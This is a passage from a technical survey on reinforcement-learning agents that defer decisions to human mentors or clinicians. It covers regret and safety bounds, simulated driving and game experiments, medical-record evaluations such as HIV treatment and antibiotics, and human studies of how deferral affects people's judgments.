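The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of next states. In both distributions the agent starts from s, but in one it takes the mentor's action for s and in the other it takes the mentor's action for s′. The condition holds automatically if the mentor would take the same action in both states. Otherwise, the two actions must have nearly the same consequences when taken in s.

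The agent only has to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state in its memory, and doesn't need to know L.

### The three reductions

The proof goes from easy problems to hard ones, and each reduction turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next.

It starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step, in a setting where mistakes have no lasting effect. The first reduction turns this into a learner that asks at random, with probability k/T per step, and ignores all the other steps. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes on average at most

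M = (T/k) · R(k)

mistakes in T steps, because the steps with questions are a random sample of them all. R(k) is small because Π contains the mentor's exact policy. It is at most d for a class of Littlestone dimension d, and of order d log k + 1/σ for a class of VC dimension d. Without an exact match in the class, typical bounds grow as the square root of the number of steps, which is too fast for the last reduction.

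The second reduction turns this learner into an agent that avoids catastrophes. At every step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its memory for a state within distance ε where the mentor took that same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.

A wrong action now adds a risk of at most Lε, because the mentor chose the same action in a state within distance ε. The total added risk is therefore at most LεM. The learner still asks the mentor questions at random in familiar states. In the published algorithm, the agent carries out its own proposal on those steps even if the mentor has just given a different answer.

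To count the questions, take first those that the agent asked although the proposal was right, and group them by the mentor's action. No two states in a group can lie within ε of each other, since the first would have made the second familiar. In n dimensions, a region of diameter D has room for only about (D/ε)ⁿ such points, up to a constant that depends on n. The remaining questions are the k random ones and at most M that followed a wrong proposal. With |A| actions, the total is of order

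k + M + |A| · (D/ε)ⁿ

The third reduction leaves the agent as it is and shows that its safety also guarantees reward. Imagine that the mentor starts beside the agent and makes a separate run. While both are in the same state and the agent takes the mentor's action, they can stay together. A wrong action separates them with probability at most Lε, so the probability that they ever separate is at most LεM. After that, the agent may lose up to 1 at each of the remaining steps. The wrong actions themselves lose at most M in immediate reward, which gives

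Regret(T) ≤ M + T · LεM

Plaut and colleagues prove a version of this for any agent that meets the safety guarantee. They split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. Since the agent never observes q_t, its safety guarantee holds for every allowed choice of q_t at once. The proof can therefore set q_t(s, a) to the probability that the next state falls in a chosen set. The bound on catastrophes then limits how far the agent's states can differ from the mentor's.

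### Rates for regret and questions

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). For two actions, and up to constants, the results are:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Total added risk | L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ) |
| Regret | L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ) |
| Questions | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ) |

In the Littlestone case, the terms with 1/σ disappear. With more than two actions, the agent can run one learner per action to predict whether the mentor would take that action. The overall bound is then the sum of the learners' bounds.

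The reductions allow slightly better settings than these. With k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)), regret and the number of questions both grow as T^(2n/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In one dimension, the exponent falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

### An example with one dimension

Suppose only a bend's sharpness matters, and it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The driver keeps speed on bends below 0.6 and brakes for sharper ones. The wrong choice adds a crash risk equal to a tenth of the difference between the bend's sharpness and 0.6, whether the car goes too fast into a sharp bend or brakes needlessly in front of other traffic. Local generalization then holds with L = 0.1.

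Let ε be 0.1. At the first bend, of sharpness 0.30, the car has no stored answers, so it asks the driver and stores "keep speed". At 0.35, its learner proposes keeping speed. The stored answer matches and is 0.05 away, which is within ε, so the car acts alone. At 0.85, the learner proposes braking, but the car has never seen the driver brake, so it asks again. At 0.65, the learner wrongly proposes keeping speed. The nearest "keep speed" answer is 0.35 away, which is more than ε, so the car asks and the driver brakes.

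The car can still make errors near the threshold. Once it has stored "keep speed" at 0.55, a wrong proposal at 0.62 passes the check, and the car takes the bend too fast, with an added risk of 0.002. All its errors fall between 0.5 and 0.7, because it can only reuse an answer stored within 0.1 of the current value.

At most six stored states that are more than 0.1 apart fit below 0.6, and at most four fit above it. So the car will ask at most ten questions about unfamiliar states, however long it drives, not counting questions where the learner's proposal was wrong. Over a longer horizon, the designer must choose a smaller ε to keep the total risk down, so more stored states fit on the line. The table uses the published settings, with d = σ = 1 and the unstated constants set to 1.

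| Steps T | Distance ε | Random questions | Questions to cover the line | Wrong proposals M | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 79 | 0.079 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0001 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1,480 | 0.015 |
| 10¹² | 0.000001 | 1 billion | 1 million | 21,700 | 0.002 |

The share of steps with a question to the mentor falls from about 12% to 1% and then to 0.1%. Most of the questions are random ones that train the learner, and far fewer are needed to cover the line.

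### If the mentor is mediocre

The agent imitates the mentor and sees no rewards, so the theorem guarantees only that it will perform about as well as the mentor. If the mentor earns 0.3 per step when it could earn 1, an agent that also earns 0.3 has no regret. Kosoy's agent, which observes rewards, can become optimal even if its advisor only occasionally takes the best action.

The guarantee is nearly worthless if the mentor is dangerous. If the mentor has a fatal accident once in 10,000 steps on average and can earn at most 1 per step, V^μ is at most about 10,000. An agent that crashes immediately then has regret no greater than that over any horizon, which counts as sublinear. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if no such mentor exists.

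The mentor must also take the same action every time it is in a given state, because every policy in Π gives a single action per state and one of them must match the mentor everywhere. The theorem doesn't cover a driver who brakes at a yellow light nine times out of ten, unless the state includes whatever leads the driver not to brake the tenth time.

### If similar-looking states need different actions

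Suppose two junctions differ by 0.001 in the agent's measurements, but the right action at one is certain to cause a crash at the other. L must then be at least 1,000, which is 10,000 times its value in the example with the bends. In one dimension the risk bound is proportional to L · T^(−1/4), so ignoring logarithms, the agent needs 10¹⁶ times as many steps to get the same bound on total risk.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray, on which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The difficulty is then finding the right measure of distance, which the theorem assumes to be exact. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem.

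Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this while asking few questions, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth states.

### If the dimension is high

The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Again taking the constants to be 1, it falls to 10% when T reaches about 10^(2n+2). That is 10,000 steps in one dimension, a million in two, and 10²² in ten, which would take about 30 trillion years at ten decisions per second. The better settings reduce the number of steps only by a factor of ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions unless something compresses it first.

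A 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko for infinitely many states has the same power of T, even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every error, so irreversible mistakes are not the reason for that power. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded decisions so that the mentor does not have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

The algorithm also needs a lot of computation. In the VC case, the learner keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of Π, which can contain up to (41T)^d policies. For 10,000 steps, this limit is 410,000 when d = 1 and about 10⁵⁶ when d = 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

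### The pessimistic agent

An agent that observes rewards may be able to outperform its mentor, but it then needs another way to avoid trying dangerous actions. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids them by planning for the worst case, whereas UCRL2-MC plans optimistically. It starts with a countable set of world models, which may depend on the entire past, and a countable set of possible mentor models. The first set must contain the true model of the world, and the second must contain the true model of the mentor. At each step, the agent does the following:

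1. It ranks the world models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a fraction b, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest value over these models is highest. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of following that mentor in that world.
4. If X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is zero, it defers. Otherwise it follows the policy from the second step.

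Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They give no rate for either result. The comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it leaves out earlier accidents.

A separate theorem covers such accidents. Let E be any event that the agent's actions could bring about and that a sufficiently simple program could recognise. If E has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it by its own action is at most

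(1 − b) / (c_E · w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model. The number c_E is the initial probability of a second model divided by w. This second model agrees with the truth until E happens, and from then on it predicts zero reward forever.

Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over this gloomy one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. If b is high enough, the agent keeps the gloomy model among those it considers. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. On the frozen lake, it would leave the first crossing to the driver. If the driver crossed and rewards continued, that would refute the gloomy model, since Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always above some positive minimum.

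The designers don't have to list the disasters they fear, but the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. With w = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, keeping the probability below 1% requires b = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. In general, nobody can compute the agent's policy in practice.

Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent need not behave like its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability at every step. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. The pessimistic agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time and earns more than the mentor, however close b is to 1.

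## Simulation experiments with modelled humans

Most of the regret bounds so far exceed the largest possible loss in a run of practical length, so they don't show how fast an agent learns. A simulation can show this, but only for one task and one model of the human at a time.

### A driver who misjudges obstacles

Balazadeh and colleagues tested UCRL2-MC on a simulated three-lane road. The car moves forward one row per step and can steer left, steer right or go straight. Each cell is clear road, grass, a stone or another car, and the penalty for driving onto it is 0, 2, 4 or 10, respectively. The other cars don't move. They fill a fifth of the cells in heavy traffic, a tenth in light traffic and none on an empty road, and the traffic level rarely changes from one row to the next. An episode lasts ten steps.

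The state consists of the traffic level and the types of the current cell and the three cells the car can reach next. Each cell has one of five types, including one that marks the edge of the road, so there are about 3 × 5⁴ = 1,875 states.

The software's policy comes from standard reinforcement learning on roads that start out empty, so it has met few cars. The simulated human looks at the same three cells, misjudges the cost of each by a random amount, and steers for the one that seems cheapest. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and spread σ. If σ is the standard deviation, a driver choosing between clear road and one other cell picks the wrong one this often:

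| Other cell | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 24% | 36% |
| Stone | 8% | 24% |
| Car | 0.02% | 4% |

The main experiment uses a modelled driver with σ = 2. This driver often strays onto the grass but almost never hits a car, so it is better than the software in traffic and worse on an empty road.

Balazadeh and colleagues ran 20,000 episodes without penalties and 20,000 with a penalty of 0.2 for each step of human control and 0.1 for each change of control. Handing control to the human for one step and then taking it back therefore adds 0.4 in penalties. When the alternative to hitting a car is driving on clear road, the handover is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 4 percentage points.

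In later episodes of both runs, the software drives on quiet roads and the human takes over as traffic increases. Without penalties, the human drives more in heavy traffic, but still for less than 60% of the steps. One likely reason is that even in heavy traffic, three neighbouring cells contain no car about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and handing over then gains little.

The baselines were UCRL2, the software alone and the human alone. UCRL2 and UCRL2-MC had similar, sublinear regret. The software and the human each had linear regret, as does any fixed policy that does worse than the benchmark.

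The experiment tests whether the algorithm can discover from experience that the simulated human drives better than the software in traffic, and how soon. Its designers built that difference in, so the experiment provides no evidence that real people drive better.

### Many teams in one environment

In a second driving experiment, ten drivers with values of σ drawn at random between 0 and 4 each shared a car with the same software for 5,000 episodes. UCRL2-MC, which pooled its observations of the road, had much lower total regret than ten separate copies of UCRL2.

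Balazadeh and colleagues also used RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer moves along a chain of six states and does best by always trying to go right. The last state has a cost of 0, and the others have costs of 1 or just under. Each team has two agents, one that goes right with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is drawn at random for each team. Episodes last 20 steps, and there are no penalties for control or switching. The best policy always gives control to the agent more inclined to go right, so this experiment doesn't test whether the learner can hand over control in some states and not in others.

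With three to ten teams and 20,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC's regret was less than 60% of UCRL2's throughout. It was also much lower with 100 teams over 10,000 episodes. The regret bounds predict a smaller advantage. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, UCRL2-MC's bound is 15% higher than UCRL2's for three teams and only 11% lower for ten.

Sharing observations may not explain all of UCRL2-MC's lead over UCRL2, because the paper also defines UCRL2 with wider confidence sets. With six states, 400,000 steps and δ = 0.05, UCRL2's sets are nearly three times as wide as UCRL2-MC's sets for the environment after the same number of observations. However, UCRL2's sets are also wider in the driving task with one team, where UCRL2-MC had no clear advantage, so sharing probably explains much of UCRL2-MC's lead with many teams.

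Another RiverSwim experiment tested the effect of the number of actions. A single team had one agent that always went left and one that always went right, and the learner chose which agent would control the next one, two, three or four steps. Treating each sequence of moves as a single action gives 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions. UCRL2-MC did worse relative to UCRL2 as the number of actions grew, but its regret stayed below 2.5 times UCRL2's, while the ratio of their regret bounds is about 4.5 at 16 actions. Only two of the 16 sequences occur, so there is much less to learn than the bound assumes.

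### The bound and the measured regret

The theorem for UCRL2-MC assumes a cost of at most 1 per step. In the driving task a step can cost up to 10.3, so the measured regret must be divided by 10.3 before it is compared with the bound.

For one team, the bound without constants and logarithms is

H√(|A||S||D|T) + H|S|√(|A|T) = 10√(3 × 1,875 × 2 × 200,000) + 10 × 1,875 × √(3 × 200,000)

which is about 0.5 million + 14.5 million = 15 million. The run has only 200,000 steps, so the regret can't exceed 200,000. Even if the agent already knew the road and only had to learn about the driver, the remaining 0.5 million would be too large to be informative. With the theorem's constants and logarithms and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 880 million.

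The table compares the bound with the plotted results. The last column covers every curve in each plot, including the baselines.

| Experiment | Bound without constants and logarithms | Largest possible regret | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 1 team | 15 million | 200,000 | below 10,000 |
| Driving, 10 teams | 25 million | 500,000 | below 8,000 |
| RiverSwim, 100 teams | 5.1 million | 20 million | below 300,000 |

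The bound is so loose for driving partly because it allows any state to lead to any other. On the simulated road, the car can see the cell it is about to enter, so only the traffic level and the next three cells are uncertain. That leaves fewer than 200 possible next states instead of 1,875. The bound also assumes that the agent visits all states equally often, whereas on an empty road the three cells ahead are all clear about a third of the time, and the agent learns fastest about the states it visits most.

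The theorem's long-run guarantee still covers cases that no simulation can, including drivers and roads designed to mislead the learner. But only the simulation shows that UCRL2-MC learned a useful way to divide the driving within 20,000 episodes. It could take much longer with a different driver or road without contradicting the theorem.

### Training software for its share of the driving

In these experiments, the software's own policy never changes. By contrast, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) train the software together with the rule for handing decisions to a human in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*. Triage here means dividing decisions between a machine and a human.

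Software that drives best alone may not be best when a human shares the driving. Suppose a car spends half its time on motorways and half in town, but its software must use the same following distance everywhere. A short distance earns a reward of 1 on the motorway and 0 in town, and a long one earns 0.7 and 0.6. Driving alone, the software averages 0.5 with the short distance and 0.65 with the long one, so its developers would choose the long one. Now suppose a human takes over in town and earns 0.8 after the deferral penalty. The team then averages 0.9 with the short distance and 0.75 with the long one. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* shows the same problem for single predictions: models trained for full automation may be suboptimal when humans take some of the cases.

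The software and the rule for when the human takes over are hard to design because the best choice of each depends on the other. Straitouri and colleagues approach this in two stages. The first uses only records of the human driving alone, so that untrained software never controls a car. The second trains the software and the rule while the human and the software share the driving, because frequent handovers may change how the human drives.

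In the first stage, the records show what happened after the human's actions, but the software may choose differently. To correct for this, the method weights each recorded step by

m(a | s) / μ(a | s)

if the software would have been in control, where m is the software's policy. Steps that would have stayed with the human have a weight of 1. If the human accelerates at a yellow light 10% of the time and the software would do so 50% of the time, each recorded acceleration counts five times. The weights multiply over successive steps, so after five such steps in a row the weight is 5⁵ = 3,125, and a few unusual journeys can dominate the estimate. The human must also sometimes take every action that the software might take, or the records contain no evidence about it.

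The method then adjusts the software's policy to lower the team's expected cost. A second set of weights determines how much each state matters in this adjustment. If the human always drives in some state, the software's policy there can't affect the cost, so the weight should be zero. But the paper's formula can give such a state a positive weight if it follows one where the software was in control. The software may then adapt to situations it will never handle, which the method is supposed to avoid.

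In simulated driving, the software and handover rule from this method outperformed several baselines, including a version of Balazadeh and colleagues' algorithm extended to this problem. Straitouri and colleagues do not prove a regret bound. They prove that the first-stage value estimates converge if the handover rule is fixed and the estimates are linear in known features. Their experiments met neither condition, since they used neural networks and a handover rule that changed during training.

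### Advice in Flappy Bird

Chen and colleagues tested their advice algorithms on a version of Flappy Bird played on a 7-by-20 grid. At each step, the bird moves forward one column and either up one cell, up two cells or down one. Each star gives a reward of 1, and hitting a wall or the upper or lower edge ends the game. The first part of the map has many stars and almost no walls, the second has many walls and few stars, and the third has both.

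The experiments simulate two players, a greedy one that goes for stars in the next column and a safe one that avoids walls there. When the next column gives them no reason to prefer one move, both alternate between up and down. They follow advice with probability 0.9, except advice to go up two cells, which they follow with probability 0.7.

The first comparison included UCB-AD, EULER (a general-purpose algorithm from 2019) and a variant of RFE-β without penalties. UCB-AD had the lowest regret with both players. It also started with the most information, since it only has to learn how often the player follows each of the three possible pieces of advice in each of the 140 states. The comparison therefore shows how useful that information is, but not how UCB-AD would perform without it.

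UCB-AD also had lower regret with players who followed 80% of all advice than with players who followed 40%. Chen and colleagues suggest that more compliant players spend less time on their own poor choices. However, regret is measured against the best possible advice for the same player, so the player's poor choices also lower the benchmark. Another possible reason is that UCB-AD initially assumes full compliance, which is closer to 80% than to 40%.

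With a penalty of β = 0.3 stars for each piece of advice, RFE-β learned to give advice mainly where the player was weak. In typical games, it advised the greedy player almost only in the second and third parts of the map, which have walls, and the safe player almost only in the first and third, which have many stars. These games were selected, so they don't show how consistently the policy behaves this way.

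Another test used the safe player on a simpler map and limited the average number of pieces of advice per game. A variant of RFE-β learned slightly faster than an existing algorithm, UC-CFH, when the limit was one. Chen and colleagues then reused the data from that run for limits of two to five. The RFE-β variant found near-optimal policies for all of these limits, but UC-CFH did not, because it had explored too little of the game.

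### Handing over to random moves

In most of the experiments by Jacq and colleagues, deferring means making a random move, so the agent should take control only where a random move would do real harm. None of the default policies in these experiments is a model of a person.

Jacq and colleagues also removed the apple from the grid with the key, door and treasure, and raised the penalty for taking control from 0.008 to 0.02 and then 0.05. The agent took control in fewer states with each increase. At 0.05, it did so mostly near the treasure and where it had to pass from one room to the next.

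Similar behaviour appeared in Atari games. In Breakout, the agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it aimed the ball and then let actions be chosen at random while the ball rolled, when no action could affect the result. In Ms Pacman, it mostly took control to escape ghosts, reach power-ups or collect several bonuses in a row.

Jacq and colleagues also compared the scores of lazy agents with those of DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent that makes every move itself, in six games where exploration is difficult. In Gravitar, a lazy agent almost matched DQN's score while controlling less than 10% of the moves. In Zaxxon, it reached 80% of DQN's score with less than 30% of the moves, and in Private Eye it beat DQN with 20% of the moves. But DQN is weak at games like Gravitar and Private Eye, so matching its score there doesn't mean the remaining moves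 were unimportant to a good player.

### What a programmed driver leaves out

The simulated driver in Balazadeh and colleagues' experiments is always equally alert. A real driver who has been watching the software may need a moment to notice what is on the road. If σ rose from 2 to 4 just after a handover, the driver's chance of choosing a car over clear road would rise from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 26. The algorithm hands over control mainly in traffic, where this error would be most dangerous. Programmers could add this effect to the simulation, but they would first need to know how large it is and how long it lasts.

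The experimenters also chose the penalties. A penalty of 0.2 penalizes each step of human control a tenth as much as driving onto grass, but the simulated drivers cannot object to being called too often. Similarly, the simulated Flappy Bird players follow the same share of advice however bad it has been. UCB-AD begins with overoptimistic advice, and a real player might stop listening before it improves. Dieckow and Murena simulated users who become less willing to accept suggestions, but they chose the rate of decline themselves.

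The simulated humans also have no information beyond what is in the state. The driver sees the same three cells as the software, and the Flappy Bird players see the same grid as the machine. The simulations therefore omit what may be the most lasting reason to involve a person, which is private information that the agent can't learn for itself. Each simulated human follows a fixed rule, as the theorems assume, so the results can't show whether real people behave that way. Balazadeh and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

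## Evidence from medical records and from real people

A simulated driver behaves as its programmer decided. Medical records are more realistic because they contain clinicians' decisions about real patients, but they show only what happened after the treatment each patient received. Experiments with live participants can also test whether being handed a decision by a machine changes how people behave.

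### Deferring now or one step later

Sequential learning to defer (SLTD), the method of Joshi and colleagues, takes a fixed treatment policy m and decides when to hand a patient over to a clinician with policy μ. It learns only from past records, so no patient has to take part in an experiment.

1. For each step of the treatment, it estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the records, along with the uncertainty of these estimates. It treats each step separately because a patient's body or a virus may change over time.
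2. It draws 200 complete models at random, favouring those that fit the records well.
3. Starting at the last step and working backwards, it calculates for every state and model the value of letting the machine act now and the value of letting the clinician act now. In both cases, later steps follow the deferral rule that it has already worked out.
4. It defers if the clinician's value minus the penalty c is higher in more than a share τ of the models.

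Both options continue in the same way, so the method's last step compares deferring now with waiting at least one more time step. Suppose deferring is better in 60 of the 200 models, a share of 0.3. With τ = 0.2 the method defers, although deferring is not worth the penalty in the other 140 models. A low τ therefore favours the clinician when the models disagree. The published rule subtracts c for the current deferral but not for later ones, so it can understate the total penalty for a treatment that needs the clinician many times.

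### Simulated patients and recorded patients

Two of the four tests Joshi and colleagues ran involved no real patients. The first is an artificial problem with eight states, seven of which earn 1 per step and one of which loses 5. In three earlier states, the machine tends to choose actions that lead to the losing state. The second test simulates ten adolescents with type 1 diabetes over 24 hours. During the day, each patient's response to insulin gradually changes into that of a different patient. The machine learned its policy on patients whose responses stay constant. The "clinician" is another program, trained on the changing patients, that sometimes acts at random.

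The other two tests use 25 drug combinations and the records of 32,960 people with HIV, covering 14 years on average. In case I, the machine prescribes a first-line therapy, and deferring means switching to a second-line therapy. In case II, the machine uses a first-line therapy intended for one subtype of the virus, and deferring means using one intended for another subtype. Clinical collaborators specified the therapies used after deferral, so μ is a recommended treatment here rather than an estimate of what the doctors in the records did.

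The table shows the average total reward before penalties, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets.

| Method | Artificial | Diabetes simulator | HIV, case I | HIV, case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Clinician alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| SLTD | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| SLTD, immediate reward only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
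| SLTD, no change over time | 5.6 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
| SLTD, one model instead of 200 | 8.0 (51%) | 36.7 (30%) | 9.3 (52%) | 6.5 (37%) |
| *Predict Responsibly* | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| *Consistent Estimators* | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |

In the artificial problem, SLTD defers in the three states that lead to the bad one. A rule that considers only the immediate reward does not defer until the patient is already in the bad state, and it performed best when set to always defer. Looking ahead made almost no difference in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of a dose appear quickly.

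In HIV case I, SLTD achieved about the same value as the clinician (14.8 ± 0.3 against 14.1 ± 0.6, a difference within the margin of error) while calling on the clinician for a third of the decisions. The two methods designed for single predictions did worse in this case than either the machine or the clinician alone, so dividing decisions poorly between the two can be worse than leaving them all to one.

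Joshi and colleagues report each method at its best setting, but they tried 66 combinations of c and τ for SLTD and only 11 settings for *Predict Responsibly*, which may have favoured SLTD. They also tested ordinary planning with an added "defer" action, which earned only 3.0 in the artificial problem and 13.3 in the diabetes simulator. Deferral was permanent in that version and the planner was not given the clinician's policy, so the result is not evidence against the Bellman equation with deferral.

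SLTD can also tell the clinician why it is uncertain, by splitting the variance of the final outcome into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a model + variance between the models' averages

More data can reduce only the second part. That part was about 1% of the total at the first deferral in one example from the artificial problem and one from the diabetes simulator. Uncertainty about the model mattered more for HIV, where using one model instead of 200 lowered the value in case I from 14.8 to 9.3.

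### Valuing a policy from records

The HIV records describe real people, but no doctor treated them according to SLTD, so its value is an estimate of what would have happened if one had.

One way to make such an estimate is with the weights m(a | s)/μ(a | s) that Straitouri and colleagues apply to records of human driving. If patient i had a total reward of R_i, and w_{i,t} is the weight for step t, the estimate over N patients is

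V̂ = (1/N) Σ_i R_i · Π_t w_{i,t}

A policy that always defers has weights of 1 throughout, so its estimated value is the average return in the records. The estimate usually becomes less certain as the policy defers less often.

The estimate is least certain when the machine prefers treatments that doctors rarely chose. Suppose a new policy gives everyone a drug that doctors gave to 2% of 1,000 similar patients. Only those 20 patients count toward the estimate, each with a weight of 50. If 12 of them recovered, the estimated recovery rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. If the policy gives the drug at two visits in a row, and doctors decided independently each time, the records will contain on average 0.4 patients who received it twice.

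Joshi and colleagues avoid these weights by fitting a model to the HIV records and simulating 1,000 courses of treatment for each method. This lets them estimate values even for drug sequences that hardly anyone received, but those estimates depend mostly on the model's assumptions. The margins of error quoted for case I come from the simulated runs and don't include error in the model. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model would bias the values.

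Hidden causes can bias the estimates from both methods. In the earlier example of a hidden condition, the patients whom the human treated averaged 1.6, but treating everybody was worth only 1. Both methods would value treating everybody at 1.6, and more records would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

### A bonus for deferring

Antibiotics are an unusual case in which records can show what every treatment would have done. A laboratory can grow the bacteria from a patient's sample and test several drugs on them. The results take days, so the doctor has to prescribe without them, but researchers can later use them to check any policy.

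*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* uses 15,806 samples from women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections at two Boston hospitals. The researchers trained policies on samples taken between 2007 and 2013 and tested them on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016. Each policy chose among four antibiotics. Two were second-line drugs, which work more often but which doctors try to use sparingly because heavy use breeds resistance.

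In the test period, doctors prescribed a drug the bacteria were resistant to in 11.9% of cases, and a second-line drug in 33.6%. One learned policy that never deferred reduced these figures to 8.9% and 30.4%. Another cut second-line use to 0.9%, but reduced the first figure only to 10.7%.

In the version with deferral, an effective first-line drug earned a reward of 1, an effective second-line drug 0.92, and an ineffective first-line drug 0.08. Deferring earned whatever the doctor's choice earned plus a bonus λ of up to 0.10. As with the intervention penalty β, the program should act only if it expects to improve on the doctor by more than λ. At λ = 0.10, it should not replace a second-line drug with an equally effective first-line one, because the switch gains only 0.08.

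The program learned to keep the cases in which doctors did worst. As the share of deferred cases rose from 45% to 85%, the reduction in inappropriate treatment on the cases it kept grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points, and the reduction in second-line use on those cases grew from 20 to 29 points.

The benefit to all patients nevertheless shrank. A deferred patient gets the doctor's own prescription, so the program changes nothing for that patient. The overall reduction in inappropriate treatment is therefore the reduction on the kept cases times their share:

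| Share deferred | Cases kept | Reduction on kept cases | Reduction over all cases | Inappropriate prescriptions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2,168 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | about 43 |
| 85% | 591 | 3.1 points | 0.5 points | about 18 |

Deferring more can still be sensible if doctors find interruptions tiring. At the higher deferral rate, the program avoids one inappropriate prescription for every 32 cases in which it acts. Returning to the lower rate would avoid about 25 more inappropriate prescriptions, but the program would have to act in 63 additional cases for each one.

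These figures assume that doctors would prescribe for the deferred patients as they did in the records, when there was no program. Joshi and colleagues likewise assume that the clinician follows μ after every handover.

### People who see mostly one kind of case

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested whether the mix of deferred cases affects people's answers. Deferral programs often send people an uneven mix because they are less confident about kinds of cases that were rare in their training data. In one set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three standard methods deferred 10% of all test images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

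In the experiment, 226 people recruited online each classified 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth", without being told whether they were right. Pesenti and colleagues randomly assigned each person to see 90% smooth images, an even mix or 10% smooth images. Accuracy on smooth images was 62% in the first group, 72% in the second and 79% in the third. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the last two was not.

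People seem to have expected a more even mix than they got. In the group with 90% smooth images, the reported accuracies imply that people answered "non-smooth" about 43% of the time, although only 10% of the images were non-smooth. People were also more likely to wrongly switch their answer after a long run of identical answers. The overall effect of the group was not significant, because people who did worse on the common kind of image did better on the rare kind. Accuracy did not fall over the 150 images, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

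This matters for the theory because μ then depends on the agent's own policy. Suppose a program correctly classifies 68% of a certain kind of smooth image. If it measures people's accuracy on an even mix, it finds 72% and starts to defer these images. If deferral makes the mix 90% smooth, people's accuracy falls to 62%, and the program should have classified the images itself. A learner that assumes a fixed μ could switch back and forth between deferring and not deferring. However, the participants were not experts, and a warning about the mix might prevent the effect.

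### Clinicians who know that the machine has deferred

People may also infer something from the deferral itself. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have more than one of these.

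Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. For the others, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or deferred, and for comparable conditions without AI.

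| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians often went along with wrong predictions, and deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments. But they missed significantly more needed treatments when the AI deferred than when there was no AI, by 11 points. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these two conditions. One possible reason is that when the AI gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians took this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

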